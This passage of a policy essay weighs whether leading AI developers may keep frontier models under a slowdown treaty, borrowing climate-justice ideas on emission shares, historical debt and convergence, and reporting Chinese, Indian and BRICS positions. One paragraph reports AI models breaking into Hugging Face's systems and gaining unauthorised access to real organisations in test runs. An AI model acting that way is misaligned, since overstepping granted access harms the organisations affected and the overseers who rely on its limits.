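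Leaders can answer that they find more incidents because they look for them and publish what they find. A developer with weaker models may also have fewer incidents only because its models can do less. Both points are fair, and few published incidents in China would not prove that Chinese systems are safer. But neither point shows that American systems are safer, and the leaders would need to show that. Until they can, incidents like these are a good reason to stop a leader from building something stronger, but a weaker reason to take away older systems that have run for years without serious trouble.

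### If another country led

Suppose China had the best models and the United States were 1.4 years behind. An American company that reached the frontier would add to the number of holders and make the race closer. If only the number of holders and the size of the lead mattered, the United States ought to hold back and leave the frontier to China.

Amodei and Anthropic would reject this, since they think it matters who holds frontier AI as well as how many do. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that democratically elected governments should set the rules for AI, because authoritarian ones are likely to use it for repression. This is a serious reason, but it concerns the character of governments, so it does not exclude latecomers such as India and Brazil, which also hold competitive elections.

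The two reasons therefore exclude different countries. The danger of having more holders is a reason to exclude India, but it would also protect China's position if China led. The danger of repression is a reason to exclude China, but not a reason for India to stay behind the United States. Someone who wants to exclude both countries has to combine the two reasons, and would then have to accept that if India had led, the United States should have held back.

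Part of Amodei's answer to latecomer democracies is to include them in an alliance. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) describes an earlier essay of his as proposing an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. The same essay treats the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny. Democracies face that risk too, especially if a later government inherits the world's most powerful AI and has no rival.

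Some people on the other side distrust the leaders in the same way. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and thinks such AI should be open and cheap for everyone.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei hopes to use the American lead over China to make AI safer, but the lead may be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

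The group therefore recommends that the United States first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The group suggests two models for this, one of which is the MIRI agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei recommends from the start.

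Lifland also estimated how much delay some of Amodei's measures would produce. In the November essay, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Under generous assumptions, this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's decision to delay one large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. They suggest that the United States could adopt such measures without losing its present lead, but would gain little time from them.

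In the worked example, a leader that paused for a year before talks would use up 14 of its 20 points. If the talks then failed, it would resume with a lead of only about five months. Amodei could also reply that AI itself may speed up safety research, and that nobody knows it will take many years. Lifland has considered this and still does not expect a solution within a year or two, but both views are judgements about research that nobody has done yet.

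Even on Amodei's more hopeful estimate, the present lead looks too short for the extra year or two he wants. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and said that stronger controls might extend it to 12 to 24 months by 2028. If he is right that critical capabilities could arrive much sooner than that, the controls would come too late to give America enough of a lead to slow down alone, and China would have to slow down as well. China could then bargain over its consent, and could ask for access to the models that the leaders keep or for a limit high enough to let it catch up.

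## The argument that past advantage gives no right to more

A latecomer whose consent the leaders need can bargain for better terms. It may also believe that the leaders owe it better terms, because being first gave them no stronger claim. It can argue this in two ways. On the equal-claim argument, everyone has the same claim to a shared resource, however much they used before. On the debt argument, past use counts against the leaders because they have already had their share.

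These arguments lead to very different results. Suppose two countries have equal populations, one has emitted 80 units of greenhouse gas so far and the other 20, and the atmosphere can safely take 60 more.

| Rule | High emitter may still emit | Low emitter may still emit | Totals, past and future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, in proportion to past use | 48 | 12 | 128 and 32 |
| Equal shares from now on | 30 | 30 | 110 and 50 |
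| Equal shares over all time | 0 | 60 | 80 and 80 |

Critics of grandfathering sometimes argue both that past emissions are irrelevant to a high emitter's share and that they reduce it to zero, but they cannot consistently hold both views.

### Equal claims

In *One World* (2002), the philosopher Peter Singer imagines a village where everyone pours their waste down a giant sink. Some households pour in far more than others, and nobody minds because the sink seems limitless. Then it starts to back up. Singer asks why anyone should now have a larger claim to the sink than anyone else, and his starting answer is that there is no reason.

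Singer therefore proposes equal emission rights per person, at about one tonne of carbon a year. Americans were then emitting more than five tonnes each, so the United States would have had to cut its emissions by at least four fifths. India, at 0.29 tonnes per person, could have more than tripled its emissions. To avoid rewarding population growth, Singer would base each country's total on the United Nations' forecast of its population in 2050. Countries could sell any rights they did not need.

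Singer thinks equal shares would be lenient on rich countries. He takes the debt argument seriously, but prefers equal shares because they are simple enough to serve as a political compromise and would probably raise welfare.

Others care more about what the emissions are for. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, two Indian environmentalists, objected in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991) to counting methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field the same way as exhaust from a large American car. The philosopher Henry Shue developed this contrast in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). On his view, a treaty is unfair if it makes poor people give up what they need to live while rich people keep their luxuries, no matter how long the rich have been emitting.

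Simon Caney, the critic of grandfathering quoted earlier, also has doubts about equal shares. People need heat, light and transport, which a country with plenty of sun or fast rivers can provide with few emissions. Caney asks why governments should equalise one source of energy and ignore access to all the others. This is a good objection to treating equal emission rights as an exact measure of fairness, but it doesn't help high emitters, because it would base shares on need rather than past use.

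### Shares already used

The economist Eric Neumayer makes the debt argument precise in *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2000). A country's historical emission debt is the amount by which its past emissions exceed an equal share per person. For each past year, one calculates

the country's emissions − (world emissions × the country's share of world population)

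and then adds up the results. A country that emitted less than its equal share has a credit.

In the example, an equal share of past emissions would have been 50 units each, so the high emitter has a debt of 30 and the low emitter a credit of 30. Adjusting their equal future shares of 30 by these amounts gives 0 and 60, as in the last row of the table. If the atmosphere could take only 40 more units, the high emitter's future share would be minus 10, because it would already have used more than its equal share of all emissions, past and future.

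Real countries differ by even more. By most counts, the United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, though it has roughly 4% of today's population. India has nearly 18% of the population and has produced about 3% of the carbon dioxide.

Neumayer's arithmetic requires only that some countries used more than others. Shue, in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), starts from unfair treatment. He argues that if one party gains an advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent, those others may ask it to carry heavier burdens until equality is restored. This gives a stronger reason to take past advantages into account, but it requires showing that the advantage was unfair.

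### Objections to counting the past

People who ran factories in 1850 did not know that they were changing the climate. Their ignorance is a good excuse against blame, and it may make charging their emissions to anyone seem harsh, but it does not change how much they emitted. Similarly, the fast eater in Schuessler's cake example has had four slices even if they didn't know that others were hungry, so they have little reason to complain if the others get the next ones.

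Those who find this too harsh can count only the emissions made after people knew of the harm, say from 1990. Suppose 30 of the high emitter's 80 units and 10 of the low emitter's 20 came after that date. The high emitter's debt then falls from 30 units to 10, and it gets 20 of the remaining 60 units while the low emitter gets 40. Countries have emitted about half of all fossil carbon dioxide since 1990, so even a late starting date leaves large debts.

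A harder objection is that many of the emitters are dead. Caney points out that Neumayer's method gives a living Briton less because a Briton in the nineteenth century emitted too much, and that counting their emissions together needs a justification. One answer is that countries outlive their citizens. British taxpayers repay bonds that earlier governments issued, and treaties remain in force after their signatories die. Shue adds that people in rich countries still benefit from early industry, through the wealth and institutions they inherit.

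The appeal to benefits is more convincing, but it changes the size of the debt. Ukraine's factories emitted a great deal in Soviet times, and Ukrainians today are much poorer than Britons. Ukraine's debt is large by Neumayer's arithmetic, but small if it depends on what living people still gain from those emissions.

The strangest objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit and is known as the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive. Without the Industrial Revolution, different couples would have met at different times, and nobody now alive would exist. The Industrial Revolution therefore did not make today's Britons better off, or today's Indians worse off, than they would otherwise have been. Caney has used this point against the claim that people should pay because past emissions benefited them.

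The non-identity problem is serious for anyone who wants compensation, which is normally meant to put victims where they would have been without the wrong. It matters less for dividing what remains. Suppose a couple meet because a painting is stolen, and their child inherits it. The child would not exist without the theft, but that gives the child no right to the painting. People who want equal shares over all time can likewise compare living people with one another, without asking how anyone would have fared if history had been different.

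These replies save the debt argument but give up part of it. If what matters is how much living people have, the past matters mostly as evidence of that, and a country that became rich cleanly should get no more than one that became rich on coal.

### What there is to share in AI

The equal-claim argument depends on the resource being something nobody made, so it fits the amount of AI risk that the world will bear much better than trained models. If that amount allows only five frontier developers, the existing five have no better claim to those places than a sixth would, except on the Lockean view that early use can create a claim.

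This argument applies mainly to permission to train. A company uses part of the risk allowance each time it trains a stronger system, but very little by running an old, safe model. Equal claims to the allowance are therefore a strong objection to letting leaders continue improving their systems while latecomers wait, but only a weak objection to letting them keep the systems they already have.

Dividing the allowance equally is difficult, though, because governments cannot split five places among eight billion people the way they can split emission rights down to the kilogram. Governments could instead give everyone an equal say in who gets the places, or a share of the income from them.

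They would also have to decide whether the equality is between people or between countries. At the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in September, China's president, Xi Jinping, said that countries should have equal standing whatever their size or wealth (Raj, 2026, *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*). That principle would give Laos as large a claim as China, while Singer's would give China's people together a claim about 180 times as large as that of Laos's people.

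Caney's point about energy applies to AI too. People need what AI can do for them, and most don't need their own country to have built it. For India, which is not yet at the frontier, analysts consider wider use of AI a more immediate concern than a slowdown, according to CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026). A treaty that gave India dependable access to good models would meet much of that need, but it would not meet the demand for control that several governments have made.

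### Whether the leaders have run up a debt

AI leaders can't use most of the excuses available to early emitters. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its best model at the time, two months earlier. The signatories of another open letter had already asked laboratories to pause training of anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Even if the leaders knew of the risk only from May 2023, nearly everything now at the frontier came later.

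The builders are also still alive, and nearly all of today's users were born before any of this began, so the non-identity problem hardly arises. But Caney's objection to treating a country as one person still applies in another form, because most Americans never trained a model. If OpenAI has had its turn, it isn't clear why a new company in Ohio should have a weaker claim than one in Bangalore. It would be fairer to count past training against the developers that did it, and against their country only to the extent that the country gained, for example in tax revenue or military strength.

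Another problem for the debt argument is that when the leaders run a year of AI risk without a catastrophe, they use up none of the next year's allowance. There has been some actual damage, though. Mithun MK (2026) recounts in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece for the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Such cases are a reason to distrust the developers, but they could not add up to a debt as large as the lead.

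Shue's principle fits AI development better than Neumayer's arithmetic does. Suppose three leading developers each added a 1-in-5,000 chance of catastrophe a year for three years. Together they exposed everyone, including people in Lagos who had no say and got few of the benefits, to about a 1-in-560 chance of catastrophe. Those people were treated unfairly even though nothing happened to them.

The unfairness of the leaders' past advantage doesn't mean that Nigeria should now be allowed to endanger everyone too. Taking turns makes sense for emissions, because a poor country can use a larger share to build the industry it lacks. A turn at imposing a risk of catastrophe is worth much less, and it would also endanger the people of Lagos. The unfairness is a better reason to stop the leaders from adding risk, and to share what they gained by taking it, than to let other countries take as much.

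Latecomers could also claim a return on what their people contributed to the leaders' training text, but that claim may be smaller than it looks. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers have used for training, a little under half the pages are in English and well under 1% are in Hindi. Many Indians write in English, so these figures understate India's contribution, but payment by contribution would still favour rich English-speaking countries. Latecomers would do better to argue that human writing is a common inheritance and that everyone should be as free to learn from it as the leaders were.

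### A baseline set while others were held back

The word "grandfathering" comes from American voting law. In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, along with their descendants. The exemption used the same date for everyone, but the law had barred almost all Black Americans from voting at that time. The Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1915.

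A limit on AI has a different purpose, but its baseline date could have a similar defect. Chinese developers have had trouble buying the best chips since October 2022, when the United States first imposed broad restrictions on sales to China. In The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Beijing finds it ironic that Washington asks for cooperation while limiting access to computing power. A treaty that used each country's current position as its baseline would turn the effect of those restrictions into an entitlement.

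The United States could reply that it had good security reasons for restricting sales. If it did, China would have no grounds to complain about the restrictions themselves, but the restrictions would still be a poor reason to give American companies more in future. A teacher who rightly keeps a pupil out of class for a week should not mark that week's test as if the pupil had been there.

India and Brazil cannot complain of this to the same degree. They fell behind mostly because they had less money, fewer chips and fewer specialists, and many of the specialists they trained moved abroad. They also didn't hold back for safety. Neumayer would still give them credit, as he does for countries that emitted little because they were poor. This is reasonable if the credit is meant to reflect who has already had a share, but less so if it is meant to reward restraint.

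The defective baseline therefore helps China most, while arguments from need favour poorer countries.

### What latecomers have said since September

China answered Amodei's first essay on pacing within two days. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and he called on all parties to promote AI's "open and inclusive development". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports his remarks. In the remarks reported there, Guo did not claim that China had a right to any particular level of AI, or that the United States owed China anything.

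The experts quoted in the article were blunter. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said that those struggling to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries will do to the United States what it would do to them.

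Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, which was wrong if Amodei and Altman are telling the truth. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that by December both men had said their companies had slowed internal development, and that Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage.

A leader with selfish motives may still propose fair terms, so the better complaint is about the terms themselves. Amodei wants to limit China's access to chips and protect the American lead while both countries slow down, which is unequal treatment whatever his reasons. But Qi also cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. The smaller the gap, the less China would lose from a limit at today's level, and the harder it is for China to claim that it has missed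 out.

At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, senior Chinese researchers objected to any slowdown in AI development. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Kanchwala takes these remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao's rule would apply to American and Chinese systems alike, regardless of either country's past.

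The leaders of BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, gave the clearest official version of the equal-claim argument in a July 2025 statement on AI governance. They called for rules that respect sovereignty and address the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South. According to D'Auria, writing for BRICS Brasil, the leaders declared that every country, whatever its stage of economic development, has the right to develop AI as well as to use it and benefit from it.

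BRICS leaders said less about AI when they met in New Delhi in September 2026. Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) mentions only AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development, and a general call for developing countries to have more say in global decisions. According to Mithun MK, the declaration recognised the risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

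Two weeks later India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem," as quoted in IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026). He meant each nation's AI models and their uses. Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reports that he had already told a meeting of Global South countries that AI must not create new divides. India has long made such objections, including its charge that the nuclear treaties amount to "nuclear apartheid".

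Taken literally, a right of each nation to develop whatever models it likes would rule out any global limit, even one that treated every nation equally. But Jaishankar was not discussing a limit, and he may have meant only that no country should have to accept another's choices.

Other speakers at the Assembly were more concerned about dependence. Mohamad Haji Hasan, Malaysia's foreign minister, said that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets". John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, feared that these countries would come to depend on technologies and rules designed elsewhere. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) quotes both. Their remarks help explain why access alone might not satisfy latecomers. A country that pays for an American model has no influence over how the developer changes it or what the developer does next.

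Mithun MK's article addresses the treaty problem most directly, because it supports a pause but still objects to grandfathering. It recommends that India propose a temporary pause with outside inspectors, agreed capability thresholds and a fixed review date, and that India also insist on wider access, public-interest computing and systems in local languages. Without these, it argues, a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". The article does not ask those already ahead in AI to delete anything. It also criticises the Indian government for never having argued that some technical progress may need to slow.

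None of these speakers and writers used the debt argument, although India and China have relied on it for decades in climate talks. Perhaps frontier AI is too new for anyone to think of it as having a history, though China may have another reason for not using the argument.

### China on both sides

China trails the United States but leads almost every other country. According to IANS, Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, told the General Assembly that companies in only two major countries hold most of the world's AI patents. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how anyone builds, tests or governs AI.

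In New Delhi, Xi offered China's support for a BRICS open-source AI community that would cooperate on large language models and training programmes. Other members could gain a lot, because Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier this summer. But China would be the senior partner, and it was considering restrictions on its own models, according to Stan's *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (2026). China could not take back the models its companies had already published, but it could stop them from publishing the next generation. India has been looking for a path between Washington and Beijing (Hindustan Times, *Xi's open-source AI pitch*, 2026).

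The argument that past success gives the United States no right to more than China applies equally to China's lead over India. A limit set at the level of the best Chinese models that barred everyone below that level from catching up would treat India the way China fears the United States would treat it. Mithun MK recognizes this and warns against a pause that would preserve the lead of both American and Chinese companies.

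The debt argument would be even more awkward for China, because its companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models. Any of these that prove dangerous would count towards China's own debt, even after subtracting what latecomers gained from them.

A Chinese company that trains a much stronger model in 2027 will also find it harder to plead ignorance, because some of the country's own senior experts have already warned of the risks. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that even frontier developers might be unable to predict when one of their systems will exceed its limits. According to Kanchwala, the panellists also agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

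## The argument for one ceiling for everyone

China could answer India by supporting the rule that nobody may keep what others may not have, which would also require China to give something up. In the strict form of this rule, every country above a common ceiling comes down to it as soon as the limit takes effect. In the gradual form, leading countries may stay above the ceiling for a time, until a fixed date or for as long as they meet certain duties, such as admitting inspectors and giving others access.

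The best-known proposals for a halt don't take the strict form. The MIRI draft lets owners keep models above its training threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a similar shutdown, Plan S, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the version his group uses, governments forbid new AIs but let existing ones keep running. The group prefers Plan A, a monitored slowdown.

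### Why leaders might have to come down

When a road gets a speed limit of 100 km/h, a driver who has always done 150 there must slow down like everybody else. The old habit doesn't make 150 any safer. Suppose governments in the worked example choose a ceiling of 90 because systems above 90 are dangerous. The leader's system, at 100, is then the only dangerous one in the world. A rule that stops the latecomer from reaching 95 but lets the leader stay at 100 would permit the more dangerous of the two systems.

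The strict form would also make leaders' warnings easier to believe. Latecomers cannot readily check how dangerous a leader's system is, and they know the leader gains if it frightens them into holding back. Some Chinese commentators already dismiss American warnings as a way to protect a lead. That accusation would be harder to make against a company that had switched off its own best model. This argument holds even if the leader has a good Lockean claim to the model, because it concerns what others will believe, not what the leader deserves.

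A leader can reply that it is not a hypocrite, since it may sincerely think that one country can hold a system safely but twenty cannot. But it then concedes that the danger comes from the number of holders, and it should accept the duties of a trustee.

The leaders in AI will not cut back alone. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, calls for a global pause, arguing that countries and companies won't risk their competitive advantage for long unless others do the same. Disagreement over the order of the steps can also wreck a deal. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty under which the Americans would destroy their bombs within three months, with a system of control to follow. The two countries never agreed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested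 its own bomb.

### Whether cutting back helps anyone

The standard objection to equality of this kind is Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be in one respect an improvement, even though it would help no blind person. Making a leading country switch off an AI that detects tumours, so that no country has one, looks like a case of levelling down.

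But one country's AI may well threaten its neighbours in a way that one person's eyesight does not threaten the blind. How far the objection applies therefore depends on how much of a threat the AI system poses to other countries.

| The leader's system | If the leader switches it off | A better rule |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and safe in anyone's hands, such as a model that reads X-rays | Patients lose and nobody gains | Share it |
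| Dangerous in anyone's hands, such as a model nobody can reliably control | Everyone is safer | Switch it off everywhere |
| Valuable mainly as an advantage over others, such as a model that plans attacks | The leader loses and its rivals gain | Switch it off everywhere, if inspectors can detect cheating |
| Useful to everyone, but dangerous if many hold it | Everyone loses some protection | Let a few keep it in trust |

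The X-ray model is a clear case of levelling down, but it doesn't justify letting only the leader keep the model, since the latecomer can have a copy. Only the last row supports an exclusive right to keep a system. A general-purpose model can belong in several rows. A model that finds security flaws for Firefox's developers could also find them for someone who wants to rob a bank, so governments would have to judge all its uses together.

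Parfit's objection is also aimed at people who value equality for its own sake, which a latecomer need not do. The latecomer may care about safety, or refuse to sign a treaty that exempts the leader. If the leader's sacrifice persuades the latecomer to accept a limit that protects everyone, that sacrifice does help someone.

The benefits lost in a rollback could still be very large. Kokotajlo's guess, as he told 80,000 Hours in July, is that even if AI progress stopped completely, the next 20 years would bring changes comparable to those of the internet as people learned to use the models they already have.

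Some of that loss would fall on latecomers. DeepSeek-R1 exceeds the MIRI training threshold, so if governments applied that threshold strictly to existing models, a clinic in Kenya that runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own computers would have to stop. Kenya might well prefer a higher ceiling with an exemption for leaders over a low ceiling with no exemptions.

Even a common ceiling would leave countries unequal, because it limits how capable a system is but not how many copies a country can run. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. With 4% of the world's population, the United States has roughly 70 times as much computing power per person as the rest of the world. If every country had the same model, Americans could still run most of the copies.

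### What a leader cannot delete

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, but its weights fit on a single consumer hard drive. Inspectors could watch an owner erase a hundred copies and still not know whether another copy remained.

They would have more success with chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in data centres too big to hide and sales records would lead to many of the rest. Suppose a country with a million advanced chips hid the remaining 1.5%, or 15,000. If running one copy of a model takes 16 chips, the country could secretly run more than 900 copies, which is far too few for a national economy but plenty for a team of hackers. A rollback would therefore take away most of a leader's commercial advantage, but perhaps little of the covert military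 advantage that its rivals fear more.

Engineers also cannot forget what they learned, so a leader that came down to a common ceiling would lose its lead in daily use but could regain it if the treaty collapsed. Suppose the leader in the worked example comes down from 100 to the latecomer's 80, and the treaty collapses five years later. At its old pace, the latecomer would need 1.4 years to reach 100. The leader might need only months because it has already built such a system, and even less time if it had hidden a copy.

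Governments could reduce this reserve by making the leader publish its methods. That would help honest latecomers, but also any country that wanted to cheat. Publication is safer while training requires huge data centres that inspectors can monitor. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, nobody will be able to verify a ban.

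Since inspectors can't confirm a deletion, sealing the weights might work nearly as well. The leader would stop running the model and encrypt the weights, and several governments would each hold part of the key, so that none could decrypt them alone. Cryptographers have known how to split a key like this since 1979. The leader could still keep a hidden copy, just as it could with deletion. But sealing would waste much less, because if researchers later found a way to make the model safe, its owner could run it again and latecomers could share it.

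### The arithmetic of convergence

For a gradual limit with a fixed end date, the climate proposal Contraction and Convergence offers a simple formula. If the move takes *T* years, a country's share in year *t* is

(1 − *t*/*T*) × its historical share + (*t*/*T*) × its equal share.

If a leader has 60% of past use and 4% of the world's population, and *T* is ten years, its share in year five is half of 60% plus half of 4%, or 32%.

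| Year | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share | 60% | 48.8% | 32% | 15.2% | 4% |

Because the share falls in a straight line, 32% is also its average over the decade, eight times the leader's equal share. A country with 18% of the population and 1% of past use would average 9.5%, about half its equal share. Convergence is therefore grandfathering with an end date. If *T* is zero, convergence becomes the strict form, and the longer *T* is, the closer it comes to permanent grandfathering.

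Negotiators who have agreed on equal shares can still disagree about important terms, such as how quickly to introduce them and who gets extra time. If the move to equal shares took three years instead of ten, the leader's share would average 12.4% over the decade. Negotiators could also give the extra time to countries other than the leader, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases did when it gave developing countries a grace period.

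The 32% assumes that the total stays constant. Emissions have to fall, so a high emitter gets its largest shares in the years when there is most to divide. If the total fell in a straight line to zero over the decade, the leader would receive 41% of everything emitted. Under a limit on AI, governments might let the total amount of training grow. If it doubled in a straight line over the decade, the leader would receive 29%. In this respect, convergence would be slightly better for latecomers in AI than in climate. But if the starting point is the actual American share of computing power, 75%, the ten-year average is about 40% with a constant total.

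The formula works for chips and training compute but not for finished models, and transition costs support a gradual schedule mostly for chips. A ten-year convergence of training rights would therefore be mainly a concession that latecomers make to get the leaders to sign.

### Formulas that pass for neutral

In climate policy, the years of transition have been easy to overlook. In 2017, Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues compared countries' Paris Agreement pledges with five ways of sharing emissions fairly. Their results suggested that rich places such as the European Union had made more equitable pledges than India or China. Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) objected in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries* that this result followed from the choice of methods. The comment's 17 signatories included Simon Caney, Henry Shue and Peter Singer.

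One of the five methods was grandfathering, which gave the United States nine times India's allocation per person. Robiou du Pont and colleagues included it because many developed countries implicitly follow it. Two others, based on equal shares and on ability to pay, began from grandfathered shares and moved gradually to those principles. With world emissions falling fast, even these two methods allocated nearly half of the remaining carbon budget according to past emissions. Under the formula, past use determines at least half of the total during the transition, and much of the budget is gone before the transition ends.

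Kartha and colleagues argue that the slow start can't be justified by the fact that no country can close its power stations overnight, because the allocations were tradable. A country with a small allocation could keep emitting by buying rights from others. The transition therefore determined who would pay, not how fast each country had to cut emissions. The same would be true of tradable permits to train AI.

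Other papers had the same problem. *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Dooley, Holz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 studies and found that ten were presented as neutral. These ten relied on grandfathering more than on any other principle. Some labelled it "inertia", blended it with equal shares, and called the blend the most viable option without addressing for whom it was viable. A widely used ranking, the Climate Action Tracker, left out many studies as statistical outliers, which excluded some ethical views. Timmons Roberts, who co-wrote the review, complains in the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Bias found in prominent "fair share" assessments of global climate action* (2021) that such rankings hide grandfathering "deep in their engine rooms".

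Dooley and colleagues go further and call it "morally perverse" to treat grandfathering as a principle of fairness. This is less convincing, because they don't discuss Bovens or Knight, who had both defended limited versions of it years before. But those defences would not justify how the ten studies used it. Knight puts the needs of poor countries first and argues for the weight he gives to past emissions, while most of the studies used grandfathering without arguing for it. Dooley and colleagues, including Caney, also doubt that emissions should be shared equally per person, so on their view even the end point of convergence needs a defence.

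Later work has concentrated on openness about the choices behind a fair share. Pelz (2025) proposes a set of "entry points", the stages at which these choices arise in any calculation, from interpreting a principle to selecting an indicator and presenting the results. Negotiators still have to decide how long a transition should be, but identifying these stages makes it harder to pass off the length as a technical detail.

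Negotiators could use the same trick in an AI treaty. An annex might say that training allowances "shall move from current capacity to equal shares over ten years". This sounds like an administrative detail, but it would give countries with more capacity now a larger total over the decade. Latecomers should ask for the annex to list each country's total for the whole period beside its final share.

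### Keeping a lead on conditions

A fixed date applies regardless of how leaders behave in the meantime. Governments could also, or instead, let leaders keep an advantage only while they admit inspectors, share the benefits or pay.

Payment is the easiest condition to measure. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) takes the EU's carbon market as a model for AI and suggests that revenue from auctioned permits could fund AI infrastructure and audits in emerging economies. Suppose a leader with 4% of the world's population bought 60% of the permits, and governments shared the revenue equally per person. The leader would provide 60% of the revenue and receive 4% of it, so it would still have the best systems but would pay the rest of the world a net 56% of the revenue. This only works if the permits are sold, and the EU at first gave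 nearly all its allowances away.

An auction does little for a country that wants its own systems, since rich companies would outbid it. A duty to give access helps more, provided that others can check compliance. For example, a treaty might require a model's owner to offer it to foreign hospitals at the same price and with the same features as to domestic ones, and to give two years' notice before withdrawing it.

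Inspection is harder to obtain. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, warns that China's leaders might fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to stronger ones in an international scheme that exposes sensitive research. If so, an inspection requirement that seems light to a latecomer could keep China out of the treaty.

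Every condition also needs a rule for what happens when leaders break it or time runs out. Mithun MK, who wants India to propose a pause with a fixed review date, does not say what should follow if the members can't agree at the review. If the leaders' exemption continues unless members vote to end it, a leader with a veto, like the two countries on the MIRI draft's Executive Council, could keep its advantage for as long as it liked. If the exemption instead lapses unless members vote to renew it, the leader has to persuade them, so a latecomer with little power should care about this rule more than almost any other clause.

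### What Plan A gives other countries

Plan A comes closer than the MIRI draft to one ceiling for everyone. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends it through a story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. Until then, both countries are under a ceiling on AI capabilities that they raise together, at the same rate. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues give estimates ranging from 5% to 20% for the chance that governments will do something like this.

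A rising ceiling lets latecomers catch up as long as it rises more slowly than they can grow. If the ceiling in the worked example started at 110 and rose by 5 points a year, the leader would reach it after 1.1 years and the latecomer after 3.3. Plan A would also make AI research public, and in *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier as a result. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares the outcome to the car industry, with many producers in many countries. But it also explains that newcomers would use capital to get the computing power to build frontier models, and most countries are short of capital. Chad, for example, could not enter such an industry, though Germany probably could.

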